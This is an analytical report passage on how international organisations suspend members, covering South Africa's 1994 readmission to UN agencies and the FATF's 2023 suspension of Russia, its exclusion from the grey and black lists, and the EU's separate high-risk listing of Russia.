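The agencies took South Africa back quickly once apartheid had ended. In 1989 the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference had excluded the government until it eliminated its apartheid policies. On 10 May 1994, the day Nelson Mandela became president, the ITU's Council decided unanimously that this had happened and let the new government resume full participation at once. ITU's *South Africa to resume its full rights in the International Telecommunication Union* (1994) explains that the Council acts for the Conference between its meetings, so it could repeal the resolution without waiting for the Conference to meet. DIRCO, which dates the Council's decision a day earlier, says the Conference formally adopted it later that year.

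The WMO restored South Africa's rights on 9 June 1994, and the WHO restored the country's voting rights the same year. The UPU also readmitted it in 1994, thirty years after the vote in Vienna. By the end of that year South Africa had rejoined the three agencies it had left. In 1995 the WMO's Congress, which had suspended South Africa two decades earlier, elected it to the Executive Council.

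## Suspending without a treaty: the FATF and Russia

The telecommunication and postal unions had no rule for removing South Africa, but they did have treaties, and South Africa's defenders could point to the articles that gave every member a place. The FATF has no treaty. When it suspended Russia on 24 February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia had no charter to appeal to, and the other members had no founding text that set out the grounds for suspending a member or how it could return.

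### A mandate without legal force

The FATF works under a mandate that its members' governments approve. The one in force in February 2023, *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019), has no expiry date. In it, the members declared that they did not intend to create "any legal rights or obligations". A legal commentary on the previous version, *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012-2020* (2015), notes that the text refers only to "members", never to "parties" as a treaty would. The commentary adds that the FATF still resembles an international organisation, because it acts in its own name and has an effective system for making countries comply.

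Every member sits in the Plenary, which takes the FATF's decisions and normally meets in February, June and October. Members commit to applying the FATF's standards, undergoing peer reviews and taking an active part in its work, and they contribute to its budget. The OECD provides the secretariat.

The mandate contains nothing on suspension, expulsion or withdrawal. The closest provision lets the Plenary decide "on membership", so any power to suspend has to come from those two words. It is reasonable to read them that way, since a body that chooses its own members can presumably also suspend one. However, the mandate also gives all members the right to attend any Plenary meeting, with no exception for suspended members. A similar provision in the ITU's convention gave rise to a serious legal objection to excluding South Africa. The objection is much weaker at the FATF, because the right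 to attend there is only a political undertaking.

The Plenary decides by consensus, which the mandate does not define. Consensus usually means that nobody maintains an objection, and three or four objectors can be enough to stop a proposal at the FATF. Reports that members "voted" to suspend Russia are therefore probably imprecise. The mandate does not provide for voting, and the FATF's statement on the suspension gave no tally, only that it "has decided".

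### Earlier threats against Austria, Turkey and Brazil

Before it suspended Russia, the FATF had threatened to suspend other members, but for weaknesses in their own defences against illicit finance. *FATF Threatens to Suspend Austria over Anonymous Passbooks* (Zagaris, 2000) reports that the FATF gave Austria until 20 May 2000 to abolish anonymous savings accounts.

Turkey came closest to suspension. In February 2007 the FATF adopted an evaluation that found serious deficiencies in Turkey's controls. Turkey improved its rules on money laundering, but more than five years later it had not fixed those on terrorist financing. In June 2012 the members agreed to start discussing suspension if Turkey had not passed adequate legislation by October. In October the FATF (2012) decided to suspend Turkey on 22 February 2013 unless the country corrected its criminal offence of terrorist financing and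 set up a legal system for finding and freezing terrorists' assets. Turkey passed legislation in time. The FATF dropped the suspension but kept Turkey on the grey list because of other weaknesses, according to FDD (2014), an American think tank.

Brazil received a milder warning. The Eurasian Group's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 16-18 October 2019* (2019) records that the FATF had complained since 2016 about Brazil's failure to fix problems found in its 2010 evaluation, especially on terrorist financing. In June 2019 the FATF raised this as a "membership concern" for the next Plenary to consider.

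These cases help to fill the gap in the mandate because they show that members had treated suspension as an available measure for more than twenty years. But they support its use only against a member that keeps failing to fix serious deficiencies identified in its evaluation, which is when the FATF described suspension as appropriate in 2012. No member had been threatened with suspension over a war. Turkey also knew exactly which laws it had to pass, whereas the FATF gave Russia no list of required laws.

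### Four steps in a year

Russia joined the FATF in 2003, according to Global Relay's *Global financial watchdog FATF suspends Russia’s membership*. Russia lost its rights in stages. The table draws on the FATF's own announcements and on Ukrinform's *Ukraine reacts to FATF failing to blacklist Russia*.

| Date | What the FATF did | What Russia lost |
|---|---|---|
| March and April 2022 | Issued a public statement, then a declaration by ministers, that the invasion ran counter to its core principles | No rights |
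| June 2022 | Restricted Russia's role | Leadership and advisory posts; a part in decisions on standards, peer reviews, governance and membership; the right to supply assessors and other experts |
| October 2022 | Added further restrictions | Its place in current and future project teams, and the right to attend regional bodies' meetings as a FATF member |
| 24 February 2023 | Suspended Russia's membership | Its remaining rights as a member |

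The FATF kept the same basic complaint throughout. In the spring of 2022 it said the invasion was contrary to its core principles. In October the FATF (2022) justified the new restrictions by saying Russia's actions "continue to violate" those principles. When it suspended Russia, it said Russia's actions "unacceptably run counter" to the principles. The penalties grew because the war continued, not because assessors had found anything new in Russia's banks or laws.

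The suspension in February 2023 took relatively little away from Russia, which had already lost its say in the most important decisions and its place in the project teams that do much of the drafting. South Africa was in a similar position at the IAEA by 1986. But the suspension was also a public judgment against Russia. The FATF's president, Raja Kumar, told reporters that it was the first suspension of any member and that Russia was "effectively sidelined", according to BusinessLIVE (2023).

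The gradual approach probably made agreement easier. A government that would have refused to suspend Russia in March 2022 could accept a smaller step in June, and each step made the next one look less drastic. The June restrictions also barred Russia from decisions on membership, so it could not block the Plenary from suspending it eight months later.

### How the members could agree

The FATF did not explain in its announcements how the Plenary adopted the June restrictions while Russia was still part of the consensus. Russia may have decided not to object, or the other members may have gone ahead despite its objection. Some bodies have an explicit rule for this situation. In 1992 the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted "consensus minus one", which let it act against a state without that state's consent, and used it to suspend Yugoslavia. The FATF's mandate contains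 no such exception.

Supporters of the June decision could argue that the Plenary may determine how it conducts its own affairs. Russia could fairly call this argument circular, because the Plenary would also need consensus to adopt a new procedure. But Russia could not take that objection to court, because the mandate creates no legally enforceable rights.

On paper, the FATF's consensus rule protects a member much better than the IAEA's two-thirds rule. Blocking a suspension at the IAEA could take 60 votes, while three or four of the FATF's 39 members might have been enough to block one in February 2023.

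China, India and South Africa had reason to hesitate over suspending Russia. All three had abstained in March 2022, when the UN General Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw its forces from Ukraine, and the FATF referred to that resolution when it suspended Russia. The FATF announces the outcome of its discussions but not each member's position, so it is unclear how strongly these three governments resisted. Under the consensus rule, however, they must at least have chosen not to block the decision.

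They may have tolerated suspension because it required nothing of their own banks. Consensus also spared them from recording a vote against Russia, much as the secret ballot did for governments at ICAO. A government could keep quiet in the Plenary and later tell Moscow it had never voted for the suspension.

The text contains one possible concession to these governments. The FATF "acknowledges" the General Assembly's resolution, a weaker verb than "supports" or "endorses". But in the next paragraph it "strongly condemns" Russia's "war of aggression", words that China and India avoided in their own statements, so if these governments bargained over the wording, they gained little.

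### The grounds for the suspension

The FATF gave two grounds for suspending Russia. It said that Russia's actions ran counter to core principles that aim to promote the security, safety and integrity of the global financial system. It also said that the actions were a "gross violation" of the commitment to international cooperation and mutual respect on which members had agreed to apply the Standards. It did not cite a failed evaluation or a recommendation that Russia had neglected.

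Neither ground comes directly from the mandate, which has no list of core principles. Its statement of objectives mentions integrity, safety and security, but as benefits of protecting the financial system from money laundering and from the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. An invasion threatens safety and security in a much more general sense. The phrase "mutual respect" does not appear in the mandate, though members promise to "work together" towards its objectives. Ukraine was not a member of the FATF, as Organiser's *Financial Action Task Force suspends Russia's membership over Ukraine war* (2023) observes, so Russia did not owe it this respect as a fellow member.

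The FATF could have made a stronger practical argument. Peer review depends on trust between members, and by 2023 many of them were using financial sanctions to restrict Russia's ability to fund the war. In the suspension statement, the FATF warned all countries to watch for attempts to evade such measures. If Russia had kept its full role, its officials could have helped write guidance on detecting evasion of sanctions against their own government. That is a good reason to keep a member out of some meetings, whatever one thinks about universality.

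The statement also mentioned reports that Russia was trading arms with countries under UN sanctions, and malicious cyber activity coming from Russia. The arms trade is much closer to the FATF's work than the invasion is, because the FATF helps governments apply UN financial sanctions against weapons programmes. The FATF expressed "concern" about these reports but did not publish findings. It is unclear how much they contributed to the decision, since the statement introduced the suspension with the words "considering the above".

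A year later, in February 2024, the FATF put much more emphasis on financial risk. It warned about Russia's growing financial links with countries under FATF countermeasures, then Iran and North Korea. It also warned about the financing of weapons programmes and about ransomware, software that criminals use to lock computers until the victim pays. These concerns fit the FATF's mandate better than a lack of mutual respect. However, the FATF added them after suspending Russia, and presented them as risks that "members" noted rather than as a formal assessment of Russia.

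The two original grounds are broad enough to cover almost any unlawful war. Israel and the United States, both FATF members, bombed Iran in 2025, and many governments called those attacks illegal. Yet in 2026 the member list on the FATF's *Ministerial Declarations* page still marked only Russia as suspended. Supporters of the FATF's decision can reply that Russia has tried to conquer territory and has fought for years, and that the General Assembly condemned the invasion by a large majority. Those differences are real, but the FATF's stated grounds do not include them as tests. In practice, whether a war leads to suspension depends on the consensus rule, because the United States could easily find three or four members to block a suspension.

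### What Russia lost and what it kept

The FATF listed what Russia would keep but not the rights it would lose, which, as at the IAEA, have to be worked out from the membership rules. Members can attend the Plenary and the working groups, take part in consensus decisions on standards and the budget, help choose the president and the Steering Group, and stand for those posts. Russia had already lost several of these rights in June 2022, and suspension removed the rest.

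The FATF said that Russia, though suspended, "remains accountable" for applying the Standards and must continue to meet its financial obligations. Under the mandate, members pay an equal basic fee and a further amount that varies between countries according to the OECD's formula. Russia is therefore expected to contribute to the FATF's budget, although it can no longer take part in approving it.

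Calling Russia's commitments "obligations" overstates what the FATF can enforce, because its mandate creates no legal obligations. The mandate has no rule for what happens if Russia stops paying. Russia has more reason to keep applying the Standards than to keep paying, because foreign banks look at how well a country controls illicit finance, and the FATF could still list Russia.

Russia also kept all its rights in the Eurasian Group, which has its secretariat in Moscow and includes China and India. Representatives of every member state attended the group's May 2026 Plenary in Turkmenistan, as did officials from the FATF's secretariat and a United States delegation, according to the Eurasian Group's *Outcomes of the 44th EAG Plenary Meeting* (2026). Russian officials therefore still had a regular opportunity to meet the people they could no longer meet as FATF members.

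The group also gives Russia an indirect connection with the FATF, because regional bodies are associate members and may attend even the closed sessions of the FATF's Plenary. The Eurasian Group's secretariat took part in the Plenary that suspended Russia. The group's short notice, *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 22-24 February 2023* (2023), gave no reasons for the suspension and directed readers to a statement by Rosfinmonitoring, Russia's financial intelligence agency. The FATF did not address in its announcement whether Russians could still attend its meetings as part of the group's delegation.

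Russia had already lost its place in a second regional body, MONEYVAL, which carries out similar reviews for the Council of Europe. MONEYVAL recorded in 2022 that Russia's membership had ended after 25 years. It ended because Russia was removed from the Council of Europe, not because of any decision by the FATF. Russia then belonged only to the regional body where it has the most influence.

Russian officials have given two accounts of the suspension that are hard to reconcile. Anatoly Antonov, the ambassador to Washington, called it "a dangerous step" that would erode global efforts against money laundering and terrorist financing, as Organiser reported. Rosfinmonitoring has stressed that the suspension places no obligations or restrictions on financial institutions in Russia or abroad, according to Вести.ru's *FATF*, a Russian state media report from October 2026. Rosfinmonitoring is right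 about the formal effect, but if Russia's banks and regulators carry on as before, the danger Antonov predicted should be small. Ukraine's finance minister also considered the measure limited, calling it "not enough" because Ukraine wanted Russia blacklisted.

### The reviews up to October 2026

When it suspended Russia, the FATF promised to consider at each Plenary whether there were grounds for "lifting or modifying these restrictions". The word "modifying" is useful because it lets members restore some rights before others.

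Russia was still suspended at the end of October 2026, after eleven more regular Plenaries. In October 2023 the FATF confirmed the suspension and repeated its warning about attempts to evade the measures against Russia, according to a summary reposted by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. The longer statement of February 2024 followed. The FATF confirmed the suspension and repeated the warning in October 2024, according to Ukrinform's *Russia not added to FATF 'blacklist' again; membership remains suspended*, and again in February 2025, according to AML Intelligence.

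The announcements about the suspension then shrank to one sentence. In October, the FATF (2025) stated that the suspension "continues to stand" and referred readers to the February 2024 statement. The FATF (2026) did the same in February and June. After the October 2026 Plenary, Russian news outlets reported that nothing had changed.

These sentences confirm that the suspension continues but give no reasons. Turkey knew in 2012 that two new laws would save its membership, whereas Russia can only infer what the FATF wants. The references to the General Assembly's resolution suggest that Russia would have to withdraw from Ukraine, and the 2024 statement suggests that it would also have to reduce its dealings with Iran and North Korea. The FATF has not made either an explicit condition.

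The consensus rule now seems to work against Russia. The FATF treats the suspension as continuing until the members agree to lift it, so they do not have to renew it at each Plenary. If lifting it requires consensus, as the mandate implies, three or four governments could keep Russia suspended even if all the others wanted it back. A group of that size might have been able to block the suspension in the first place.

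### The next evaluation

Russia's government appears to care a good deal about its technical rating. In late November 2026, Olga Polyakova, deputy governor of Russia's central bank, told a parliamentary committee that the bank was preparing for an FATF assessment in 2028, according to *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026), a report by the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ. She said Russia was taking it very seriously because it needed to keep trading fully with "friendly" countries. A week later, on 1 December, President Vladimir Putin told an investment forum that Russia follows international standards against money laundering, RIA Novosti reported.

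This is consistent with the terms of the suspension. Russia still has to apply the Standards, so the FATF and its partner bodies have a reason to check whether it does. Polyakova hopes Russia will repeat the result of its last evaluation, in 2019, which she says placed it among the five best countries. She expects a commission from the FATF to carry out the next one. The Eurasian Group may take part, because the FATF often evaluates a country jointly with its regional body.

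However, a peer review of a suspended member would be one-sided. Other members would assess Russia, which has been unable to send assessors to their reviews since June 2022. If the suspension lasts until 2028, the Plenary would also adopt the report on Russia without Russia's participation.

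## Separating membership from the technical verdict: why Russia was not blacklisted

The FATF suspended Russia without putting it on the grey list or blacklist, though the evaluation Russia expects in 2028 could put it on one of them. Ukraine first asked the FATF to treat Russia as a high-risk country in April 2022, according to RBC-Ukraine, and Russia was still on neither list after the October 2026 Plenary. Friendly governments helped keep it off. Russia had also done well in its last evaluation, so anyone who wanted it listed had to base their case on its conduct rather than its ratings.

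### How a country reaches the lists

A committee called the International Co-operation Review Group oversees the listing process. As the FATF explains, the group takes up a country for one of three reasons:

- The country takes no part in a regional body, or holds up publication of its evaluation.
- A FATF member or a regional body nominates the country because of a specific risk of money laundering, terrorist financing or weapons financing.
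- The country has had a poor mutual evaluation.

The FATF uses numerical thresholds to decide what counts as a poor evaluation. Assessors rate a country's laws and institutions against 40 Recommendations, on a scale from compliant to non-compliant. They also rate how well the system works in practice, from high to low, on 11 goals called Immediate Outcomes.

A country that enters the process because of its evaluation has a one-year observation period to fix the main problems. If it makes too little progress, a regional group of reviewers drafts an action plan in consultation with it. The country's government must commit at a high political level to finishing the plan on time, and the FATF then adds the country to the grey list (FATF, 2025). A country that another government has nominated does not get the observation year, so it could be listed sooner.

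Action plans are specific. The FATF asked Angola, for example, to investigate and prosecute more money laundering and to give its authorities quick access to information about who really owns a company. The country reports regularly on its progress. In June 2026 the FATF removed Algeria and Namibia from the grey list after successful visits to both countries.

Blacklisted countries can have action plans too. Iran has one, but its latest reports showed no material change, according to the FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action*.

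### What a listing requires of banks

The listed government must do most of the work that grey-listing requires. The FATF expects banks to take the country's weaknesses into account, but does not ask them to apply extra checks to every customer from there. In October 2026 the US Treasury's financial crime office told American institutions to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their policies, Newsroom America reported. EU law is stricter. The EU normally copies the FATF's listings into its own list of high-risk countries, and banks in the EU must then apply enhanced due diligence, which means finding out more about the customer, the source of the money and the purpose of the transaction.

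When the FATF blacklists a country, it calls on all governments to require enhanced due diligence. In the most serious cases, it also asks them to take countermeasures, such as limiting financial dealings with the country.

Even a grey listing can reduce capital inflows. *Russia Lobbies Mexico, MidEast to Stave Off New FATF Restrictions* (Nardelli, 2023) cites a 2021 International Monetary Fund report that found the fall to be large and statistically significant.

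### Russia's ratings

Assessors from the FATF and two regional bodies evaluated Russia in 2019. They praised its use of financial intelligence but found that it needed to investigate more complex cases of laundering, especially of money sent abroad, and that its penalties for banks were too weak to deter them. The table compares the ratings in the FATF's *The Russian Federation's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019) with the thresholds for review. The last column includes the changes in the Eurasian Group's follow-up report, *Russian Federation* (2023).

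| Result that leads to a review | Russia in 2019 | Russia after December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 of 40 Recommendations partially compliant or non-compliant | 5 | 3 |
| At least 3 of six key Recommendations partially compliant or non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| At least 9 of 11 outcomes moderate or low, with two or more low | 5 moderate, none low | Not rated again |
| At least 6 of 11 outcomes low | 0 | Not rated again |

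Russia was far from meeting any of the thresholds. The 2023 reviewers came from China, India and Uzbekistan. They raised three ratings because Russia had tightened its rules on freezing assets and on trusts, and lowered one because it had not regulated businesses that deal in cryptocurrencies. According to the Eurasian Group's *On publication of the follow-up report of the Russian Federation* (2024), the FATF checked the report for quality and consistency and published it in February 2024, a year after suspending Russia. So the technical process continued regardless of the suspension.

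Even if the reviewers were generous because their governments had good relations with Russia, refusing all three improvements would still have left Russia with only six weak ratings out of 40.

Russia's effectiveness ratings warrant caution because they date from 2019, long before the full-scale invasion, and were never as impressive as Russian officials suggest. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Russia's money laundering risks* calculates an average effectiveness score of 58 percent and warns against taking such numbers at face value. Russia may have avoided the thresholds without having a clean financial system.

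The FATF grey-listed South Africa and Nigeria through its usual process, after evaluations found serious weaknesses in their controls. It listed both at its February 2023 Plenary and removed both at its October 2025 Plenary, Interfax reported. Neither country had to change its foreign policy. Of the three countries, only Russia lost its membership rights, although it had cleared the thresholds.

The members could suspend Russia by agreeing that its invasion was incompatible with membership. To grey-list it, they would have needed to identify strategic deficiencies in its financial defences and a set of reforms to correct them. The 2028 evaluation could supply evidence of such deficiencies. The FATF (2024) criteria for the new round of evaluations give priority to reviewing FATF members that meet the conditions for referral, and Russia is still a member.

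### Ukraine's case

Ukraine's supporters could not rely on the evaluation, so they had to use the second route, a nomination based on specific risks. Ukraine is not an FATF member, so it needed a member or a regional body to make the nomination.

The most serious accusation by the Ministry of Finance of Ukraine concerned North Korea. In October 2024 its *FATF Upholds Russia's Membership Suspension; Fails to Blacklist* said that Russia had supplied oil in return for military support and had fired North Korean ballistic missiles at Ukrainian cities. North Korea had also sent troops. Such trade with North Korea breaks UN sanctions that Russia voted for. The FATF's seventh Recommendation requires governments to apply the UN's financial sanctions against weapons programmes, so this part of the case clearly falls within the FATF's mandate.

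Ukraine also accused Russia of buying drones and missiles from Iran, selling it fighter jets and linking the two countries' banking systems, Ukrinform reported. Iran was on the blacklist throughout, but most UN sanctions on it did not come back into force until September 2025, so it was harder to show that each of these dealings broke UN rules.

Before the October 2023 Plenary, Ukraine's Ministry of Finance said in *Ministry of Finance urges the FATF to blacklist russia* that President Putin had admitted spending $1 billion of state money on the Wagner mercenary group, and that Russia had let terrorists and criminals use its cryptocurrency exchanges. The evidence about Wagner's funding was strong, but calling that funding terrorist financing depends on accepting that Wagner is a terrorist group. The Security Council, where Russia has a veto, has never listed it as one.

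Other parts of Ukraine's case had little to do with finance. Nardelli reports that in June 2023 Ukraine cited the destruction of the Kakhovka dam as an act of terror, although Russia denied responsibility. Ukraine also described the transfer of Russian nuclear weapons to Belarus as the financing of proliferation. These claims made it easier for Russia to say that Ukraine was asking the FATF to judge the war.

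Sanctions evasion is a more complicated charge. The FATF's Recommendations cover UN sanctions but not the separate sanctions the United States, the EU and others have imposed on Russia. A Russian company that buys banned computer chips through a third country may break American law without breaching an FATF standard. But people who evade sanctions often use front companies to hide their involvement, and the FATF requires governments to find out who owns companies.

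The main difficulty is that Ukraine was accusing the Russian state itself, while FATF evaluations usually test whether a government can stop other people's crimes. In December 2023 the Eurasian Group's reviewers raised Russia's rating on Recommendation 7 because its banks now had to freeze the assets of people on the UN's lists within 24 hours. This improved the rules but did not address the accusation that the Russian government was trading in arms with North Korea. An action plan for faster freezing would not do much to address it either.

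Russia could still be listed. North Korea's own weapons programme is a government activity, and the FATF has blacklisted the country. The nomination route also exists for risks that an evaluation might miss. Russia's dealings with North Korea were a good reason to open a review, but they did not justify blacklisting Russia without one.

### Fourteen nominations

Polyakova, the Russian central banker, also told parliament in November 2026 that Russia's opponents had nominated it for the lists 14 times, according to ПРАЙМ. The FATF held 14 regular Plenaries between Ukraine's first request and her statement, so Russia's opponents probably tried at every one. Polyakova called the requests politicised and said there were no formal grounds for a listing.

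| Plenary | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2022 to February 2023 | The FATF restricted and then suspended Russia but did not list it |
| June 2023 | Ukraine cited the dam, cyberattacks and the arms trade; the members did not agree |
| October 2023 | Ukraine added Wagner and cryptocurrencies; the FATF kept the suspension in place |
| February 2024 | The FATF warned about Russia's links with Iran and North Korea but did not list it |
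| June 2024 | Russia's status stayed the same |
| October 2024 | Several governments reportedly rejected a new request |
| February 2025 to October 2026 | Russia's status stayed the same at six Plenaries |

After the June 2024 Plenary in Singapore, Rosfinmonitoring pointed out that Russia still held the presidency of the Eurasian Group, according to Report.az's *FATF maintains Russia's suspended membership status* (2024).

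In October 2024, Ukraine had to convince an internal FATF body, which was due to meet on 22 October, to recommend its proposal to blacklist Russia before the members would formally consider it. Comsure's *Russia FATF's 'blacklisting' rejected by China, India and others* (2024), which reposts a Reuters report, lists China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa among those that rejected the request. Two of Reuters' sources added Brazil. Five objectors would be more than enough to prevent a consensus, and South Africa could object even though it was on the grey list.

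Another of Reuters' sources said that the members had postponed the proposal to gather more evidence. If so, some governments may have had doubts about the evidence as well as the politics. The FATF declined to comment. TASS, the Russian state news agency, claimed in *FATF avoids putting Russia on its penalty lists* that the FATF had found "no objective reasons" for a blacklisting. But a failure to reach consensus does not show that the evidence was inadequate.

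### Threats and trade

Russia had also lobbied hard. In May 2023 The Japan Times (2023) carried a Bloomberg report that Russia had threatened to upset defence and energy deals with India unless it helped to prevent a listing. Nardelli's report the following month, based on documents and officials from NATO countries, describes similar warnings to other governments:

- Turkey could lose tourists and face billions in losses on projects such as the Akkuyu nuclear plant, which Russia was building.
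- Saudi Arabia could lose a planned Russian nuclear plant, and a Saudi investor's stakes in Russian energy companies would be at risk.
- Mexico could expect "serious difficulties" in projects with the oil company Lukoil and with Russia's Mir payment cards.
- Malaysia could have trouble with supplies of helicopters and fertiliser.

Russia estimated that Turkey and the United Arab Emirates would each lose almost 1 percent of their national income. It also tried to arrange a meeting with Brazil, India, China and South Africa before the June Plenary.

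Some of these messages were ordinary warnings, since enhanced checks would have made payments slower and more expensive and hurt trade even if Russia had not retaliated. The message to India, as Bloomberg described it, was a threat. It is hard to know how much difference the messages made, because India and China had their own reasons to protect trade with Russia.

The lobbying shows that Russia took a listing far more seriously than its suspension. It complained to these governments that they had not spoken up against the suspension, but it threatened them with lost trade to avoid a listing.

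### Politics on both sides

Russia argued publicly that the "geopolitical situation" lay outside the FATF's competence and that further measures would discredit the organization. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Banks use the lists to judge how well a country controls illicit finance. If the FATF also listed countries for starting wars, a bank could no longer tell from a listing whether a country had weak financial controls or had started a war. Listed governments would also have less reason to reform their laws if they doubted that reform would get them removed.

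The FATF has a lot to lose here. By October 2024 it had publicly identified 112 jurisdictions, and 85 of them had made the necessary reforms and left the process, according to figures reproduced in SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*. The FATF decides for itself when reforms are sufficient, so these numbers do not prove that crime fell, but they suggest that governments believe they can get off the list by following the plan.

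Some advocates of blacklisting wanted to use the list in the way Russia complained of. A 2024 commentary in The Kyiv Independent suggested that a blacklisting could serve as a "bargaining chip" in peace negotiations. If governments removed Russia from the list in exchange for a ceasefire, banks could learn nothing about Russia's controls from the removal.

Ukraine replied that Russia had politicised the process first. Its finance minister, Serhii Marchenko, accused Russia of "blatant politicising of a neutral, rules-based process" by pressuring members. Timothy Ash, an investment strategist, told The Kyiv Independent that the blacklisting "should have been a slam dunk" (*Anti-money laundering watchdog refuses to blacklist Russia*, 2024). In RUSI's *Ukraine rails against decision to exclude Russia from anti-money laundering blacklist* (2024), Tom Keatinge, the think tank's financial security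 expert, described the FATF as "fractured in matters of geopolitics".

Their criticism has force too. If a government can stay off the list by threatening its trading partners, a country's absence from the list also becomes less informative. Keatinge added that, in countries indifferent to Russia's conduct, a blacklisting would have made banks and regulators examine the payments they handled. Western banks already had sanctions to worry about, so a listing would have made the most difference in countries such as India and Turkey. But these countries also stood to lose the most trade, and the FATF could not act without the consent of those that were members.

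It is harder to establish whether politics distorts FATF listings more generally. FinIntegrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026), a guide for businesses, says the whole process is designed to be "rigorous, technical, and apolitical", but describing that aim cannot show whether the FATF achieves it.

The lists weighed heavily on poorer countries. *FATF explains why it has not blacklisted Russia* (O'Donoghue, 2025) reported that in February 2025 the FATF added Nepal and Laos to the grey list and again left Russia off. That October, Bulgaria and Monaco were the only European states among the 20 jurisdictions on the list. The FATF had changed its criteria in 2024 to ease the burden on the least developed countries, and it expected the change could halve the number of low-capacity countries it listed in the next round.

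But this pattern need not come from political bias. Poor countries often lack the staff and money to supervise banks well, so they would probably score badly even in an honest evaluation. Influence also does not always protect a country. The FATF grey-listed Turkey and South Africa, both members of the G20. A fairer test would compare countries with similar ratings and check whether the friends of powerful members were listed less often.

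Any bias would probably enter when governments choose whom to nominate, judge whether a country has made enough progress, or withhold consent in the Plenary, because these decisions give them the most discretion. They have little at the first stage of an evaluation-based review, where the thresholds are numerical. Russia met none of those thresholds, so the dispute over blacklisting it took place entirely in the discretionary part of the process.

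### The European Union's own listing

After the October 2024 defeat, Ukraine's finance ministry said that individual governments could put Russia on their own high-risk lists without waiting for the FATF. It led a working group that pressed the EU to act, according to CEE Legal Matters' *European Commission Adds Russian Federation to High-Risk Jurisdictions List*.

In July 2025 the European Commission gave itself until the end of the year to assess any country that the FATF had suspended but not listed. Russia was the only such country, and on 3 December the Commission added it to the EU's list. *EU Adds Russia to AML Watchlist* (2025) describes this as a departure from the FATF's policies. The final text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/46* (2025), appeared in the Official Journal on 9 January 2026 and took effect 20 days later.

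The Commission gave three grounds in the memorandum to its earlier text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1675* (2025):

1. Russia's financial intelligence unit lacks independence, because it answers directly to the president. Russia has also restricted cooperation with "unfriendly countries", which include many EU members.
2. Information about the real owners of Russian companies and trusts is unreliable and hard to obtain, and recent reforms made the system more opaque.
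3. Russia's limited regulation of crypto-assets does not meet FATF standards, and hostile actors exploit the gap to launder money and evade sanctions.

The third ground is consistent with the 2023 follow-up report, which had lowered Russia's rating on the same subject. The other two conflict with earlier ratings. In 2019 the assessors gave Russia's financial intelligence unit the top rating, and in 2023 the reviewers raised the rating for transparency of trusts. The Commission's findings and the earlier ratings could both be right, because the follow-up report covered changes only up to July 2023 and concentrated on written rules. But the Commission called its work a preliminary analysis of "immediately available information", which is much less thorough than a full peer review.

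The first ground is also partly circular. The Commission faulted Russia for being "no longer part of" the relevant international forums. Russia had restricted some cooperation itself, but other governments had shut it out of the FATF and MONEYVAL because of the war. The Commission then treated its absence as a weakness in its financial controls.

The Commission said separately that Russia's cooperation with North Korea had created an acute risk of weapons financing, but noted that the current EU directive gives no legal basis for acting against that risk. New rules will provide one in July 2027. The risk was therefore not a formal ground for the EU's decision, although it was the most relevant part of Ukraine's case at the FATF.

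Banks and other regulated businesses in the EU must now apply enhanced due diligence to business relationships and transactions involving Russia. Existing sanctions target particular people, companies, goods and services, while the listing makes any Russian connection a reason for closer checks. Squire Patton Boggs' *Hard-wiring Russia Risk Into EU Law* (2025) says EU law now treats Russia as a "structural" risk as well as a sanctioned state. The EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, called the listing "a key step" towards stricter checks on Russian entities, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Commission Adds Russia to Money Laundering High-Risk List* (2025).

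The listing also bars organisations that manage EU funds or guarantees from beginning or renewing operations with entities established in Russia, unless the work physically takes place there and involves no other risk factors.

Ukraine's foreign intelligence service predicted in October 2026 that the EU would become "toxic" for Russians' bank accounts by the end of the year (Костенко, 2026, *Територія ЄС за підсумками 2026 року має стати токсичною для банківських рахунків*). Ukraine has an interest in encouraging that belief, and the effect of the listing would be hard to separate from that of sanctions.

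The existing categories on the Commission's list follow the FATF's, and Russia fit none of them. The Commission therefore created a new category for countries that the FATF has suspended but not listed, and Russia is the only entry. The FATF had kept its decision on Russia's membership separate from its technical verdicts, but the EU used the suspension as the trigger for its own verdict. If the FATF lifts the suspension, Russia will no longer fit this category, even if none of the three deficiencies has changed.

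## Judging whether a suspension worked and deciding when to end it

The FATF has kept Russia suspended for more than three and a half years without explaining what would end the suspension. Its members may not agree on the answer, because governments can vote for the same suspension for different reasons. Some want to change the state's conduct, while others want to protect the body's work, deter other states or simply condemn what happened. Each aim needs its own test of success and affects how the suspension should end.

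### What would count as success

A suspension meant to change a state's conduct succeeds if the state stops sooner, or gives up more, than it would have without the penalty. A change that merely comes afterwards is not enough. South Africa joined the NPT after years of threats at the IAEA, but probably for other reasons.

A suspension meant to protect the body has worked if the body functions better without the member. IGCC's *Five questions on how the Council of Europe deals with Putin* explains that keeping a member that rejects the body's values can damage the body's credibility, but excluding that member closes a channel of influence. Russia's expulsion from the Council of Europe cut Russians off from the European Court of Human Rights, to which they had sent large numbers of petitions. Steininger (2021) finds that human rights systems in Europe, the Americas and Africa have been reluctant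 to suspend or expel members because of the effect on the population. A technical body can also lose data and expertise, as the marine science council ICES did when it excluded Russia.

Deterrence is harder to judge, because it works when another government considers the same act and decides against it. A fall in the number of suspensions proves little, since it could mean fewer offences or less willingness to punish them. Suspensions from international organisations peaked in 2013 and then declined until 2022, according to Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger all had coups late in that decline or soon after it, so deterrence is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline. A better test would compare governments that had reason to expect punishment with those that expected powerful allies to protect them.

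A vote to suspend a state condemns it whether or not the state changes. The condemnation is more damaging when some of the state's usual allies vote for suspension than when only its rivals do.

### What the comparative research found

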